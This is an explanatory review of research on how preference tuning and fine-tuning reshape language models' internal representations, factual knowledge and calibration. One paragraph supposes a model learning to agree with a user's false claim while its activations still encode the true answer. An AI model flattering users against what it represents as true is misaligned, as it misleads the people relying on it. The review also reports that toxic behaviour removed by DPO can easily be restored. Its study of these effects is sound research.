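In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal workings of base models with those of tuned versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. They first located where the models process simple facts. For example, they give a model the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" and the false one "The city of Seattle is in France", then copy one piece of its internal activity from the first run into the second. If the model's output moves from "false" towards "true", that piece carries the relevant information. Repeating this for every layer and word shows where the model processes the fact.

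The maps for the base and tuned Llama models were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on seven sets of statements. The researchers had set the weaker half of the effects to zero, so the comparison could miss small changes. When they copied activity between the models, activity from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned one, but the reverse often failed. So tuning had kept the old representations usable while adding new ones.

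Du and colleagues also looked for a "truthfulness direction", the average difference between a model's activity on true and false statements. This direction was very similar before and after tuning. On six sets of statements, a probe based on the base model's direction classified statements from the tuned model's activity about as accurately as a probe made for the tuned model. But tuning greatly changed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Adding the tuned model's own refusal direction to its activity made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

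This pattern fits a change in behaviour better than a change in what the model represents as true. However, their figures also show a possible improvement. With a separate probe for each model, average accuracy on the six sets was 89.5% for the base Llama, 90.6% for a version with only supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% for Meta's fully tuned version. Much of the last gain came from statements about cities, and accuracy fell on two sets. Meta's version was also fine-tuned on different data from the other tuned model, so the gain can't be credited to preference tuning. Tests on simple statements of fact also can't show whether a model keeps track of a changing situation.

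A smaller experiment isolates DPO. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used it to make GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, less likely to write toxic text. Part of each layer adds up a list of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{output}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the network's current internal state, $v_i$ is a vector that makes certain words more probable, and $k_i$ determines which states activate $v_i$. The function $\sigma$ turns the match between $x$ and $k_i$ into a strength $m_i$. The researchers found several vectors that promoted insults and obscenities.

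They then trained the model on machine-made pairs of toxic and harmless text, stopping after about 6,000 pairs. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many tiny changes across the network had shifted $x$ away from the states that switched those vectors on. This is consistent with the small distance DPO moves the weights of larger models. The researchers could easily switch the vectors on again and restore the toxic behaviour.

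The experiment shows that preference tuning can change what a model writes while leaving the underlying ability in place. The same could happen with facts. If labels reward agreement, a model might learn to accept a user's claim that the ball is in York while its activations still encode Leeds as the location. However, the experiment tested toxic language rather than a world model, and a current model may behave differently from the 2019 model it used.

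### Teaching facts that the base model lacks

A better world model might also require new facts, and these are hard to add through fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model many factual questions, 170 times each, using various prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, as with the fact that Benedict is in Hubbard County. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

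The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it also gave more wrong answers to other questions. A simple formula described test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U$$

$K$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, $U$ is the same share for unknown facts, and accuracy is in percent. If half the training facts are unknown, accuracy should reach about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, then fall to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too.

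Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. After 50 passes through the data, the model correctly answered only 56% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right. Stopping early avoided most of this harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies most factual knowledge and that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use it.

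They used supervised fine-tuning and left DPO for future work. Preference labels seem even less suited to adding facts, because any new fact would have to come from the text of the answers. Preferences could still help a model use facts it already has, as they probably did in Apertus 1.5 8B.

### Confidence after preference tuning

A good world model should also represent uncertainty. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a 70% probability. The usual measure is the expected calibration error:

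$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Researchers sort $n$ answers into groups for which the model has similar confidence. Group $b$ has $n_b$ answers with average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$, and a share $\mathrm{acc}_b$ of them are correct.

RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated but hardly changed its exam scores, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The formula for ideal tuning shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time on such questions. If the reward model scores the more probable answer 0.2 higher than the other and $\beta$ is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or 7.4. The model's confidence rises to about 95% while its accuracy stays at 70%, so its calibration error on these questions rises from zero to about 25 percentage points, although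 its knowledge has not changed.

A comparison of three related Mistral models suggests that preference tuning is a cause of miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the version trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the true probabilities, but DPO's loss does not.

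This damage seems to mainly affect how the model reports its uncertainty. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a pretrained model's confidence to correct a tuned model's, without an answer key. For a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, this cut the calibration error on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4%. The chat format also contributes. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

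*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Alibaba's tuned Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size it compared. Tuning as a whole therefore need not harm calibration, but Qwen3's tuning involved several methods, so the result doesn't show what preferences contributed. What developers reward may also affect calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing.

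### Labelling what is realistic

Preference labels can train a world model directly if people judge which of two sequences of events is more realistic. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, tested this idea on small networks that predict what happens next in simple games. They replaced the reward in the Bradley-Terry model with the probability that the network gives to a sequence of events:

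$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\sigma\big(\ell(A)-\ell(B)\big),\qquad \ell=\sum_t\log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

$\hat T$ is the probability the network gives the next state $s_{t+1}$, given the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. Training on a label makes the preferred sequence more probable relative to the other, much as DPO does with answers.

The effect of preference tuning on a world model depends heavily on what labellers are asked. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that a player can walk through a wall in a maze. A labeller asked which sequence is better at reaching the exit may prefer the one that goes through the wall, and this label would reinforce the error. The same labeller would reject that sequence if asked which is more realistic. Preference data usually comes from the first kind of question.

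Networks learning a world from scratch needed about a million labels, or at most 125 kilobytes of information, to match or beat networks trained on 1,000 observed moves. Improving an existing world model took far fewer labels. Networks first trained on 500 observed moves in mazes of 10 by 10 squares predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. Training them further on 1,600 labels, which hold at most 200 bytes, raised this to 93.2%, or to 97.2% when the labels focused on situations where the networks were most uncertain.

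This is direct evidence that preference labels can improve a world model, and it supports the distinction between creating an ability and making it reliable. But a program that knew the true rules supplied the labels, so they contained no human error. The worlds were also tiny compared with the one a language model has to represent. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, training on 100,000 labels for evenly chosen situations made a pretrained network slightly worse, while concentrating on uncertain situations improved it.

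Training data that is more informative than preference labels works better when it is available. *From Word to World* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model to predict what happens next in text-based environments, using data that described the outcome of each action. In three structured environments, between 91% and 96% of the model's simulated sequences of actions also worked in the real environment. In an open-ended online shop, the figure was usually below 80%. Fine-tuning on such data can therefore produce a useful world model for a particular setting.

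### The missing comparison

Few, if any, published tests of state tracking seem to compare a language model immediately before and after preference tuning. The closest evidence covers simple facts, confidence or toxic language, and mostly shows changes in how models use and report what they already represent. This is weak evidence that preference tuning doesn't improve a world model, because most of these studies didn't test for such an improvement.

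Researchers could test directly whether preference tuning improves a world model by comparing the released training stages of an open model such as Olmo 3. At each stage, they could describe the same situation in several ways, move objects around in it and ask the model where they are. They could also train a probe at each stage to read the locations from the model's activations. If the answers improved but the probe's accuracy did not, the model would probably have become better at reporting locations, not at tracking them. If the probe became more accurate and altering the activations it read also changed the answers, that would be good evidence of a better world model.

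Researchers would also have to train on labels about consistency to find out whether human preferences could improve a world model. They could train one copy of the model on pairs in which people chose the more consistent account of a situation, and another on the same pairs with shuffled labels. The test should include kinds of error absent from training. *World Models in Words* (2026) uses this design for DPO on descriptions of physical changes in images, to check whether the model has learned physical consistency or only how to spot a familiar type of mistake.
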